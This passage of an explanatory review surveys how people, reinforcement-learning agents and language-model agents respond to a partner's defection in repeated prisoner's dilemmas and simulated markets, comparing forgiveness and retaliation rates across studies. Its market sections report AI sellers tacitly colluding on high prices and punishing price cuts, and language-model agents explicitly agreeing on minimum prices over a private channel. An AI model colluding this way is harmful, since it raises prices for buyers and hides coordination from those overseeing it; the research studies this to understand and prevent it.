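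There is less evidence that people play win-stay, lose-shift. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski found in a 1996 experiment that subjects who had just defected on a cooperator rarely cooperated in the next round, and took this as a sign of the strategy. But the same subjects also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, when a win-stay, lose-shift player would. Fudenberg and colleagues think their behaviour looks more like some form of grim trigger. Such players would not recover from an accidental defection the way a win-stay, lose-shift pair does.

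### How people respond to a first defection

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 subjects at Harvard play repeated games with a 7/8 chance of another round, so the average game lasted eight rounds. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Control sessions used error rates of 1/16 and zero. Subjects knew the error rate and were told when their own move had been changed, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

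In the three versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, subjects cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, they did so in 13% to 42%. Many subjects said afterwards that they gave the partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and started defecting only after the partner's second or third defection.

When players sometimes make errors, it can be reasonable to infer that a defection after several rounds of cooperation was an accident. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be someone who always tries to cooperate or someone who always tries to defect, and either one does the opposite by mistake 1/8 of the time. Two rounds of cooperation followed by a defection are then seven times as likely to come from the cooperator, so the chance that the defection was an accident is 87.5%. Without errors, every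 defection is deliberate.

In some of these games, a generous tit-for-tat player could not safely forgive this often. When cooperating gave the partner 4 units, the formula for the limit on forgiveness puts the highest safe rate at 43%, even without errors. Subjects could be more lenient towards a first defection because many remembered more than one round and treated repeated defections more harshly. The researchers estimated that 65% used rules with a memory longer than one round when there were errors, compared with 28% when there were none.

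The most common cooperative strategies in the noisy games were tit-for-two-tats, a variant that punishes for two rounds, and lenient forms of grim trigger that wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection before defecting permanently. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift were both fairly rare. No strategy accounted for more than 30% of subjects in any version of the game, and a substantial number of subjects always defected, even where this paid badly. The share of grim strategies is uncertain, because games averaging eight rounds are too short to distinguish permanent punishment from punishment that lasts several rounds.

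Leniency seems to have protected cooperation against occasional errors. When cooperating gave the partner 8 units, subjects cooperated 78% of the time if there were no errors and 82% of the time if the error rate was 1/16, even though about two-thirds of eight-round games at that rate would contain at least one error. Cooperation dropped to 59% when the error rate was 1/8.

People were slower to repair cooperation once it had broken down. In games with errors, subjects who cooperated at first, then defected after the other player did, returned to cooperation in only 18% to 33% of the following rounds. The range was 6% to 28% in games without errors, so errors made less difference to whether subjects resumed cooperating than to how they first responded to a defection.

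Camerer and colleagues replicated the study's main result in 2016, finding a statistically significant effect in the same direction, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online record of replications.

A follow-up experiment showed that much of the damage from errors comes from not knowing what the other player meant to do. In *It's the thought that counts* (2015), subjects could see their partner's intended move as well as the actual one, and they cooperated about as much as people do in games without errors. Most of them responded only to intentions. But when the gains from cooperation were small, some subjects punished defections they knew were accidental.

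Deliberate first defections are common too. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against computer opponents, and many cooperated at first and defected later, possibly because they were trying to guess the last round. Some of Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects said they had cooperated at the start and then defected, hoping their partner would mistake the defection for an error. This trick works better the more readily players excuse a first defection.

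### What this predicts for two retaliating agents

When two agents answer every defection with one of their own, what happens next depends on whether later stray moves are cooperation or defection. Random errors are as likely to end alternating retaliation as to turn it into mutual defection. JOSS's stray moves were all defections, so its match with tit-for-tat could only get worse. An agent that is occasionally tempted to defect but never cooperates by accident will probably behave like JOSS.

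The length of a run of mutual defection should depend on how often each agent cooperates after a round in which both defected, written P(C|DD). Tit-for-tat and JOSS never do, so a run between them would last until the game ended. If two people each independently cooperated after 18% to 33% of such rounds, at least one of them would cooperate after roughly a third to a half of them. This would restore mutual cooperation only if the other player responded by cooperating, and an agent that keeps defecting once it has defected would not.

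The human results also suggest a test for agents whose strategy isn't written as an explicit rule. Researchers could show an agent the same history twice, ending in the other player's first defection, and tell it in only one case that moves go wrong at a known rate. If the agent allows for accidents as people do, it should cooperate much more often when told about the errors. An agent that plays strict tit-for-tat would defect both times.

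## How agents trained by reinforcement react to a defection

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger stay the same however badly they score, but an agent that learns by reinforcement changes its rule as it plays. It makes a move more often if that move earned high rewards and less often if it earned low ones. A defection can therefore affect both the agent's next reply, which its current rule determines, and its later play, because the points it earns after the defection change that rule. Two learning agents can end up in lasting mutual defection without either retaliating.

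### Why learners without memory drift into defection

Suppose agents A and B have no memory of earlier rounds. Each can then adjust only one number, its probability of cooperating. If A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, A's expected score in a round is

3xy + 0 × x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1 × (1 − x)(1 − y).

The gradient of this score with respect to x shows what A gains by cooperating slightly more often:

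3y − 5y − (1 − y) = −(1 + y).

This is negative whatever B does. Policy gradient methods, a common family of learning methods, change an agent's behaviour in small steps in the direction that raises its own score. They therefore always lower x, and do so fastest when B cooperates most. B's gradient is −(1 + x), so y falls too. If both agents start by always cooperating, and each step changes their probabilities by 1% of the gradient, both always defect after 69 steps, and their average score falls from 3 points a round to 1.

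Each learning step raises an agent's score against its partner's present behaviour, but the partner's step lowers that score by more. No betrayal starts the decline and neither agent punishes the other, though a record of their moves could look like a worsening feud. Making the agents more forgiving would not help, because they have no memory and so cannot retaliate.

### What memory adds

An agent that remembers the last round can learn a different response to each outcome. Its current move can then affect its partner's next move, so cooperating can earn it more points later. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each move is worth in each situation. Here the situation is what both players did in earlier rounds. After each move, the learner shifts its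 estimate for that move towards the points it earned plus δ times the best estimate for the new situation. It usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to explore.

Against tit-for-tat, a Q-learner with enough exploration can learn that cooperation pays when δ is above 2/3, but only because tit-for-tat punishes defection.

Early in training, both agents move mostly at random. Their moves don't depend on the last round, so neither punishes the other for defecting. Defecting therefore earns more, and both learn to defect. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) similarly argues that a seller cannot learn to keep prices high from a rival that sets prices at random, because the rival never punishes a price cut.

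Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested independent learners in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. The agents remembered one round, which made reciprocity possible. Each agent had five probabilities to adjust, one for its opening move and four for its response profile. The payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. In 50 training runs with a policy gradient method, the agents typically learned to defect whatever had happened in the last round, and rarely learned to reciprocate. Their average payoff was −1.98, close to the −2 for mutual defection.

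### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, instead has each agent calculate how its own behaviour will change its partner's next learning step. It adds a term to the usual gradient:

(how much B's rule affects A's score) × (how A's rule changes B's learning step).

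If A cooperates after B cooperates and defects after B defects, B's own gradient points more towards cooperation, which benefits A. The extra term therefore pushes A towards reciprocity, but only if the agents have memory. In the memoryless game above, the term equals −(4 − x) times B's assumed learning rate, so it makes A defect sooner. B gains 2 points by defecting when A cooperates and only 1 when A defects, so A speeds up B's drift towards defection by cooperating more often.

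With memory, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. The LOLA pairs' average payoff was −1.06. When a LOLA agent met an independent learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so the method also lets an agent exploit a simpler partner to some extent. Agents that learn tit-for-tat this way also share its vulnerability to slips, at least once their rules stop changing after training.

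LOLA also needs access to the partner's rule, or an estimate of it, and assumes that the partner is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each tries to steer the other's learning without allowing for the other doing the same.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related method, Advantage Alignment, to train models that cooperate but resist exploitation. When an agent's recent rounds have gone worse for it than expected, the method pushes it towards moves that hurt its partner, so the training itself includes a form of retaliation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents exploited learning partners in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma and guided them towards cooperation in a modified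 version.

### How Q-learning sellers respond to a price cut

The best-known evidence on learned punishment comes from simulated markets. Two sellers can cooperate by both charging high prices, but each gains in the short run by defecting, which here means undercutting the other. Their cooperation comes at the buyers' expense, so its collapse is often better for everyone except the sellers. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as an outcome in which the agents earn more than in the one-round equilibrium and a third party does worse than it would there. It proposes preventing collusion by disrupting the punishments that sustain it.

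In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning sellers set prices simultaneously in each round. Each seller could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had set in the previous round. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.9. The sellers had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. They tried prices at random at first and gradually stopped experimenting. A session ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

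In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, the sellers ended up with 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned over competition. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. The table shows the average response to a small cut in sessions where both prices had settled at 1.78.

| Period | Seller forced to cut | Rival |
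|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.74 (forced) | 1.78 |
| 2 | About 1.55 | About 1.55 |
| Next few periods | Rising gradually | Rising gradually |

In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The rival's first response was about the same size whether the forced cut was small or large. On average the cut lowered the deviating seller's long-run profits by 3% to 4%, and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

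The drop in period 2 is the strongest sign that this was punishment. If the sellers had been drifting back to their usual prices, they would not both have dropped to 1.55 after one of them cut its price to 1.74. The seller that cut first lowered its price again even though its rival's last price was still high, which suggests that its learned strategy took the coming price war into account. The sellers then returned to cooperation together, much as two win-stay, lose-shift players do after one defects by mistake, but more slowly.

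In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every possible pair of starting prices. Calvano and colleagues use the random exploration during training to explain why no seller in these experiments learned grim trigger. Sooner or later one seller would have cut its price by chance, and permanent punishment would have trapped both at low prices. Strategies that could restart cooperation therefore earned more. This suggests that agents are more likely to learn to resume cooperation after a defection if they meet many accidental defections in training.

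In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues studied markets where a seller can't always tell whether its rival cut its price or demand fell. Both events set off price wars, so sellers punished rivals even when the real cause was a fall in demand. But they also learned to end the price wars, which were harshest at first and then faded.

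### Objections to the pricing results

Sellers' prices can stay high even when the sellers aren't punishing each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) separates genuine collusion, which relies on rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, where the algorithms haven't discovered that undercutting would be profitable. It shows mathematically how Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices through spurious collusion. The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise blame imperfect exploration for much apparent collusion. Another explanation, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) attributes to Banchio and Mantegazza, is that sellers learning at the same time make correlated errors in their estimates, which can keep prices high without any threat of punishment.

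Calvano and colleagues partly answered this objection with controls. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, charged close to the competitive price. So did sellers that gave little weight to future profits. When the researchers cut the discount factor, which plays the role of δ, from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. But another result supports the objection. Sellers that started with very high estimates for every price and did no random exploration colluded almost perfectly, and the group later classed high prices of this kind as spurious. The response to the forced price cut is therefore better evidence of punishment than the price level.

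Training time is a more practical problem, because the sellers typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and often about a million. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* estimates that a million periods would take dozens of years if prices changed about once an hour, whereas evidence from German petrol stations suggests that real pricing software took a couple of years to raise margins. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise long before learning was complete, and that firms could train their software in simulation first.

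They tested how well this training carried over by pairing each trained seller with a new rival. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Each pair had evidently learned its own way of coordinating. An agent that can restart cooperation with its training partner may not be able to do so at first with a new one.

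The results also depend on the design of the market. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and punishments became longer and harsher. When another seller entered and left at random, punishments were mild enough that many price cuts were profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that when sellers can see demand rise and fall, Q-learning reproduces the price cycles that the theory of collusion predicts, which would be unlikely if the high prices came only from poor learning.

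Most of these experiments measure what sellers do after they stop exploring. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) instead examines how often Q-learners cooperate while they are still exploring at random, including in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It finds that this depends on how well a cooperative equilibrium withstands the exploration. A pair that could sustain cooperation in principle may still spend much of its time recovering from exploratory moves.

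### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of training time because they are already trained when they enter the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next period. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Prices still rose above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result for the newer GPT-5.2.

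The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Sellers whose prompt repeated that they should not undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. The other prompt, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether planning to avoid price wars helped keep prices up. They went back to earlier points in the runs, erased the agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. Erasing the notes may explain part of the change, but the opposite effects show that the sentence's content mattered.

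The GPT-4 agents retaliated much less than these fears would suggest. With the prompt that stressed profitability, when the competitor's price was one unit lower, the agent's price in the next period was only 0.10 units lower on average, and the effect roughly halved each period after that. With the other prompt, the agent's price was 0.02 units lower. Calvano and colleagues' sellers responded to a forced cut of 0.04 by lowering their price by more than 0.2. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 figures are averages over ordinary price changes, not responses to a forced cut.

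When agents can talk, they can agree on prices without learning from punishment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price. In runs with a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In separate runs without direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic links such collusion to the agents' similar behaviour, which also led agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to defect all at once.

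Anthropic also counts the price matching as collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed minimum price. Sellers with identical costs would charge the same price under full competition too, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost. It also doesn't report what the agents did when one of them broke an agreement, so the experiment shows how quickly language models can start to collude but not how they would punish a defector.

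## How language-model agents respond to a betrayal

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model doesn't change as it plays; only its prompt does. Researchers test how it responds to a defection by either defecting against it in a game or describing a defection and asking for its next move. The responses vary with the model, how much of the match the prompt includes, and sometimes a single sentence added to the prompt.

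### GPT-4 and a partner that defected once

The first detailed evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a programmed partner that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0 for T, R, P and S. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine, finishing with 90 points to its partner's 10. If it had cooperated in those nine rounds, it would have scored 72 and its partner 82.

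The result is hard to interpret because the partner never retaliated, so each further defection earned GPT-4 10 points instead of 8. A player following grim trigger would have made the same moves as one exploiting the partner's cooperation. GPT-4 also knew the length of the game, which makes constant defection the equilibrium. But it probably wasn't reasoning backwards from the last round, since it opened by cooperating and, in further tests, didn't change its play in the final round.

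Akata and colleagues then varied the prompt by reordering and relabelling the options and expressing the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. In all but two of these variants, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds. Both exceptions used coins, so the wording had some effect, although the researchers concluded that GPT-4's unforgiving play didn't depend on the prompt. When they told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which looks more like exploitation than punishment.

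GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea borrowed from Fudenberg and colleagues' work on people. It still punished the defection in round 2 and cooperated in round 3 only because its partner had cooperated first, as tit-for-tat would have done. It was less generous than most of Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects, who let a first defection pass when they knew about errors.

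### Older models against random opponents

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran a second early experiment in *Nicer Than Humans*. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so defections could come at any point in the game. The researchers repeated each game 100 times and quizzed the models on the rules and the history to check that they understood both.

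Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 usually didn't defect until the other player did, but they differed in how much defection they tolerated. Llama 3 cooperated in almost every round when its opponent always cooperated, and in fewer than 30% of rounds otherwise. Llama 2 mostly defected against opponents that defected often, and became much more cooperative once the opponent cooperated in about 60% to 70% of rounds. GPT-3.5's cooperation increased more gradually as its opponent cooperated more. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents that defected more often than not, and it never reached full cooperation with one that always cooperated.

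Llama 3's play most resembled grim trigger at every level of hostility, which fits its low cooperation rate. Against an opponent that defects 10% of the time, a grim trigger player cooperates for only about ten rounds out of 100, because it stops cooperating for good after the first defection, which comes around the tenth round on average.

These results don't show whether the models could end a run of mutual defection, because a random opponent doesn't respond to what the model does. Forgiving it gains nothing and defecting always scores higher, so Llama 3's harshness was the more profitable policy. Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, especially when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. But their human benchmark came from games between people, who do respond to each other.

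Llama 2's behaviour also depended on how much of the game's history its prompt included. Against an opponent that always defected, it began defecting within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but with the whole history it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not show this effect.

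Developers have since replaced all the models in these two experiments, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Response profiles from tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros measured responses to a much wider range of opponents. They ran seven tournaments, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Six tournaments mixed two models with ten classic strategies. The seventh combined three rival models with random players and a program that used Bayesian inference to guess its opponent's strategy. Successful players multiplied from one phase to the next. The researchers used small models, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and ran each condition only once.

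From the recorded moves they calculated each model's response profile, shown here with the model's own move first.

| Model | Tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Classic strategies, 10% termination | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | Classic strategies, 25% termination | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | Three rival models, 10% termination | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
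| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classic strategies, 10% termination | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classic strategies, 25% termination | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three rival models, 10% termination | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Three rival models, 10% termination | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Most of these differences don't show up in overall cooperation rates. With classic strategies and a 10% termination probability, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of rounds and Gemini in 85%, but GPT-4o mini was more than four times as likely to forgive a defection.

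When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so that no punishment could make cooperation worthwhile, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of rounds and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. GPT-4o mini retaliated five times, and its forgiveness rate of 0.167 implies that it had only six chances to, because most matches ended before it could answer a defection. These figures don't quite support Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of its play there as unconditional cooperation.

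In the 10% tournament with the more advanced models, Gemini averaged 37.65 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift and 21.90 against grim trigger. Grim trigger's unforgiving response to defection seems to explain the gap. Gemini occasionally defected against both strategies, but only win-stay, lose-shift would ever return to cooperation.

The gap in scores probably exaggerates the effect, because the scores are totals from matches of random length. Matches in that tournament averaged 9.6 rounds, worth about 29 points with full cooperation. No player can average much more than 3 points a round against win-stay, lose-shift, so Gemini's 20 matches against it must have averaged about 12 rounds, and some of the difference was luck. An older version, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 29.34 and 24.55 against the same two strategies, a much smaller gap.

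The response profiles have a similar weakness because each one averages over many opponents. A model that meets grim trigger will go through many rounds of mutual defection (DD) in which cooperating would be pointless, and these rounds lower its measured rate of cooperation after DD. In a tournament that added a random player at every phase, forgiveness after a defection rose to 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and 0.11 for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to noise, but each condition was run only once, so a change in the mix of opponents could also explain it.

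If the profiles were fixed rules, the four-state Markov chain would give the length of a feud between two copies of the same model. With the 10% figures from the classic field, two Gemini 2.5 Flash players would take about 145 rounds to return to mutual cooperation after one slip, and two GPT-4o mini players about 55, both longer than any match could last. With Claude 3 Haiku's figures from the other field, two copies would recover in just under three rounds. These times are calculated, not observed, and the averaging probably makes the long ones too long.

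### Profiles of newer models

Researchers can measure an agent's rule without this averaging by describing each situation to the agent directly. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told each model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move. They used the usual payoffs and neutral labels for the moves, and repeated every question 50 times. The last column of the table predicts what would follow if one of two copies of a model defected by accident, calculated by entering the measured profiles into the Markov chain. Nobody has observed this outcome in play.

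| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Calculated result of one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alternating retaliation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Cooperation after 9.5 rounds on average |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lasting mutual defection |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Cooperation after 3.2 rounds on average |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Cooperation after 3.9 rounds on average |

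All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them always retaliated after a defection. The models differ in how they behave once mutual defection has begun.

Suppose two GPT-5 agents, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake. B always defects in the next round, and A defects again with probability 0.46. If both defect, they both go back to cooperating in the following round. If A cooperates instead, B has defected alone, and the process repeats with the roles reversed. It takes an average of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, rounds for both to defect at once, and cooperation returns one round later.

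GPT-5 never forgives a defection directly, so a pair can return to cooperation only after both players defect in the same round. A player that makes amends too soon delays that return. Claude's profile is the rule called firm but fair. It always makes amends by cooperating after it defects on a cooperator, so two copies never defect in the same round and keep taking turns defecting.

Further slips would eventually help, because almost any single slip ends the alternation. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, this happens after about 50 rounds on average. Over a long game, a pair of Claude profiles would then average 2.74 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

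The gap between Gemini and the other two models, GPT-5 and Llama, is wider in points lost than in waiting time. A single slip would lose a pair of Geminis 26 or 27 points, because about 5.7 of the 9.5 rounds before they recover would be rounds of mutual defection. It would lose a GPT-5 pair about 6 points and a Llama pair about 4. The estimate for Gemini is also the least certain. Gemini cooperated after mutual defection 21 times out of 50, and the 95% interval that Pal and colleagues give for that rate, 0.29 to 0.56, corresponds to waits of between 18 rounds (at 0.29) and 6 rounds (at 0.56).

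When different models are paired, Claude and Llama would take about seven rounds to recover from a slip, because Llama sometimes forgives. Claude and GPT-4o would never recover. GPT-4o would defect in every round while Claude switched between cooperating and defecting, so Claude would average 0.5 points a round and GPT-4o would average 3. Only Claude keeps trying to restore cooperation, so this pattern differs from both alternating retaliation and lasting mutual defection.

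Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments between the measured profiles. Claude's profile came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments in which each profile also played a copy of itself. But neither player ever defects when Claude's profile plays its copy, so its weakness after a slip could not lower its score in those games.

### What a second round of history changes

The same researchers also tested each model with a prompt that described the last two rounds. This changed the answers enough to reverse some of the results above.

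| Model | Result of one slip, one round shown | Result of one slip, two rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alternating retaliation | Both defect every second round, and one defects in between |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperation after 9.5 rounds | Lasting mutual defection |
| GPT-4o | Lasting mutual defection | Lasting mutual defection |
| GPT-5 | Cooperation after 3.2 rounds | Cooperation after 5.7 rounds |
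| Llama 3.3 70B | Cooperation after 3.9 rounds | Cooperation after 1.2 rounds |

These results are again calculated from the measured answers. Claude's change is the most surprising. When shown one round, it always returned to cooperation after defecting on a cooperator, but when shown two, it never did so if the round before its defection had been mutual cooperation. It also defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had defected on it two rounds earlier. After a slip, two copies would earn an average of 1.75 points a round, less than two tit-for-tat players would.

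Gemini cooperated after mutual defection only if both players had cooperated in the round before it. After a slip, mutual defection never directly follows mutual cooperation, so the pair would stay in mutual defection.

The other two models used the extra round to judge the defection better. Llama forgave a first defection after mutual cooperation in 38 of 50 trials but always retaliated against a second in a row, much like tit-for-two-tats. GPT-5 behaved a little like contrite tit-for-tat. If GPT-5 had defected on its partner and the partner then defected on it, GPT-5 cooperated in 46 of 50 trials, as though the retaliation were deserved. However, its partner kept punishing it half the time, which is one reason recovery takes longer.

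An agent in a real match usually sees many more than two rounds. Pal and colleagues paired live models for ten rounds with the full history in the prompt. Their games can't show which profile is closer to how agents play in longer matches, because no player ever had to respond to a betrayal. When the models were told that the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round, when nobody could respond.

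### How the models compare with people

Most of the models are less forgiving than the human subjects in Fudenberg and colleagues' study, who forgave a first defection 13% to 42% of the time even in games without errors. Of the five models in Pal and colleagues' study, only Llama forgave when shown one round, and it did so 26% of the time. In the tournaments with classic strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's forgiveness rate was below the human range, and GPT-4o mini's was in the lower half of it. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were more lenient when they played with other language models.

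After cooperation has broken down, the order is partly reversed, with some models returning to cooperation more readily than people. People who had started retaliating seldom cooperated again, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection when they saw only the last round. If that held in live play, such agents would both start and end feuds quickly. The comparison is inexact because the human figure covers all the rounds after a person began to retaliate, while the models' figure covers only responses to mutual defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about as reluctant as people to return to cooperation.

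Pal and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues put models through the same prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors experiments as people. The models used some of the same rules of thumb as people but applied them rigidly and responded less to context. The test in which Akata and colleagues warned the model about mistakes is still the most direct test of whether a model allows for accidents, and it covered only GPT-4.

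### How far the wording of the prompt decides the result

The main objection to all these measurements is that they may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Pal and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence at a time to a basic prompt, which already defined the final reward as the total number of points. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" therefore gave the models little new information, yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from usually or always cooperating in the first round to never doing so. GPT-5 and Llama still always cooperated in the first round, but both became less likely to cooperate after a defection.

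Cooperative instructions also had uneven effects. When the models were told to think about fair outcomes, Gemini forgave a defection in 48 of 50 trials, while the other four each forgave between 0 and 3 times. When all five were told to "be a saint", four cooperated in every situation. Llama still retaliated against every defection, although it had been the only model to forgive any under the basic prompt.

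Telling Llama the chance that the game would end after each round also changed its behavior. Even at a 1% chance, it went from sometimes forgiving to playing grim trigger, although a game likely to last that long gives a player good reason to repair cooperation. Claude's behavior didn't change, even when the chance was 50%. GPT-5 adjusted in the direction theory predicts, with its rate of making amends after defecting on a cooperator falling from 86% to 18% as the chance rose from 1% to 50%. Akata and colleagues had found that GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt gave any chance of the game ending.

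The layout of a prompt can change how often models cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described each model as a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, and the researchers wrote this description as plain prose, a bulleted list and a table of labels and values, without changing its meaning. Switching between two of these formats changed the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 76 percentage points, with 30 runs of each format. The same switch changed another model's rate by only 1 point.

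A shift of 76 points is larger than many of the differences between models in the tables above. Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should claim no more than such checks support and should run them separately for each model. By that standard, the measured profiles describe a model under one prompt and don't justify calling a whole family of models "forgiving" or "ruthless". Pal and colleagues' 50 repetitions don't solve this problem, because they repeat the same wording at settings that make the answers nearly deterministic.

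The objection applies less to patterns that recur across different prompts. GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tournaments, and four of Pal and colleagues' five models nearly always retaliated at the first opportunity. Ye and colleagues' result also concerns the overall cooperation rate, which alone can't show whether a change of format made agents defect first more often, retaliate more, or both.

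### Strategies that models write in advance

Having a model write its strategy before a match keeps the wording of the prompt from changing its moves partway through. In a 2025 study summarised by Pal and colleagues, Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, neutral or cooperative strategies in ordinary language. The models then turned these strategies into computer programs, which competed in tournaments where successful players multiplied.

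Aggressive strategies usually did badly, so populations rarely ended up aggressive. Errors were a bigger problem. When the simulations included them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies fell into mutual defection more often and scored lower. Some prompts improved the strategies' performance but also made them more alike. With this method, the prompt matters only while the model is writing the program. The finished program responds to the same history in the same way, apart from any random choices written into it, so a developer can insert an error and see how two copies respond before either plays against a real partner.

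## Why a language model keeps punishing

Three things could keep a language model defecting after another player has defected on it. Its prompt may still show defections from long ago. If so, changing that record should restore cooperation even with the same partner. The model may instead have concluded that the other player is hostile, in which case changing what it believes about that player should change its moves even if the record stays the same. Finally, the delay before each reply may affect how retaliation proceeds, and then changing only the delay should change how often the agents cooperate.

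### How much history the agent sees

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and showed the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran every setting three times.

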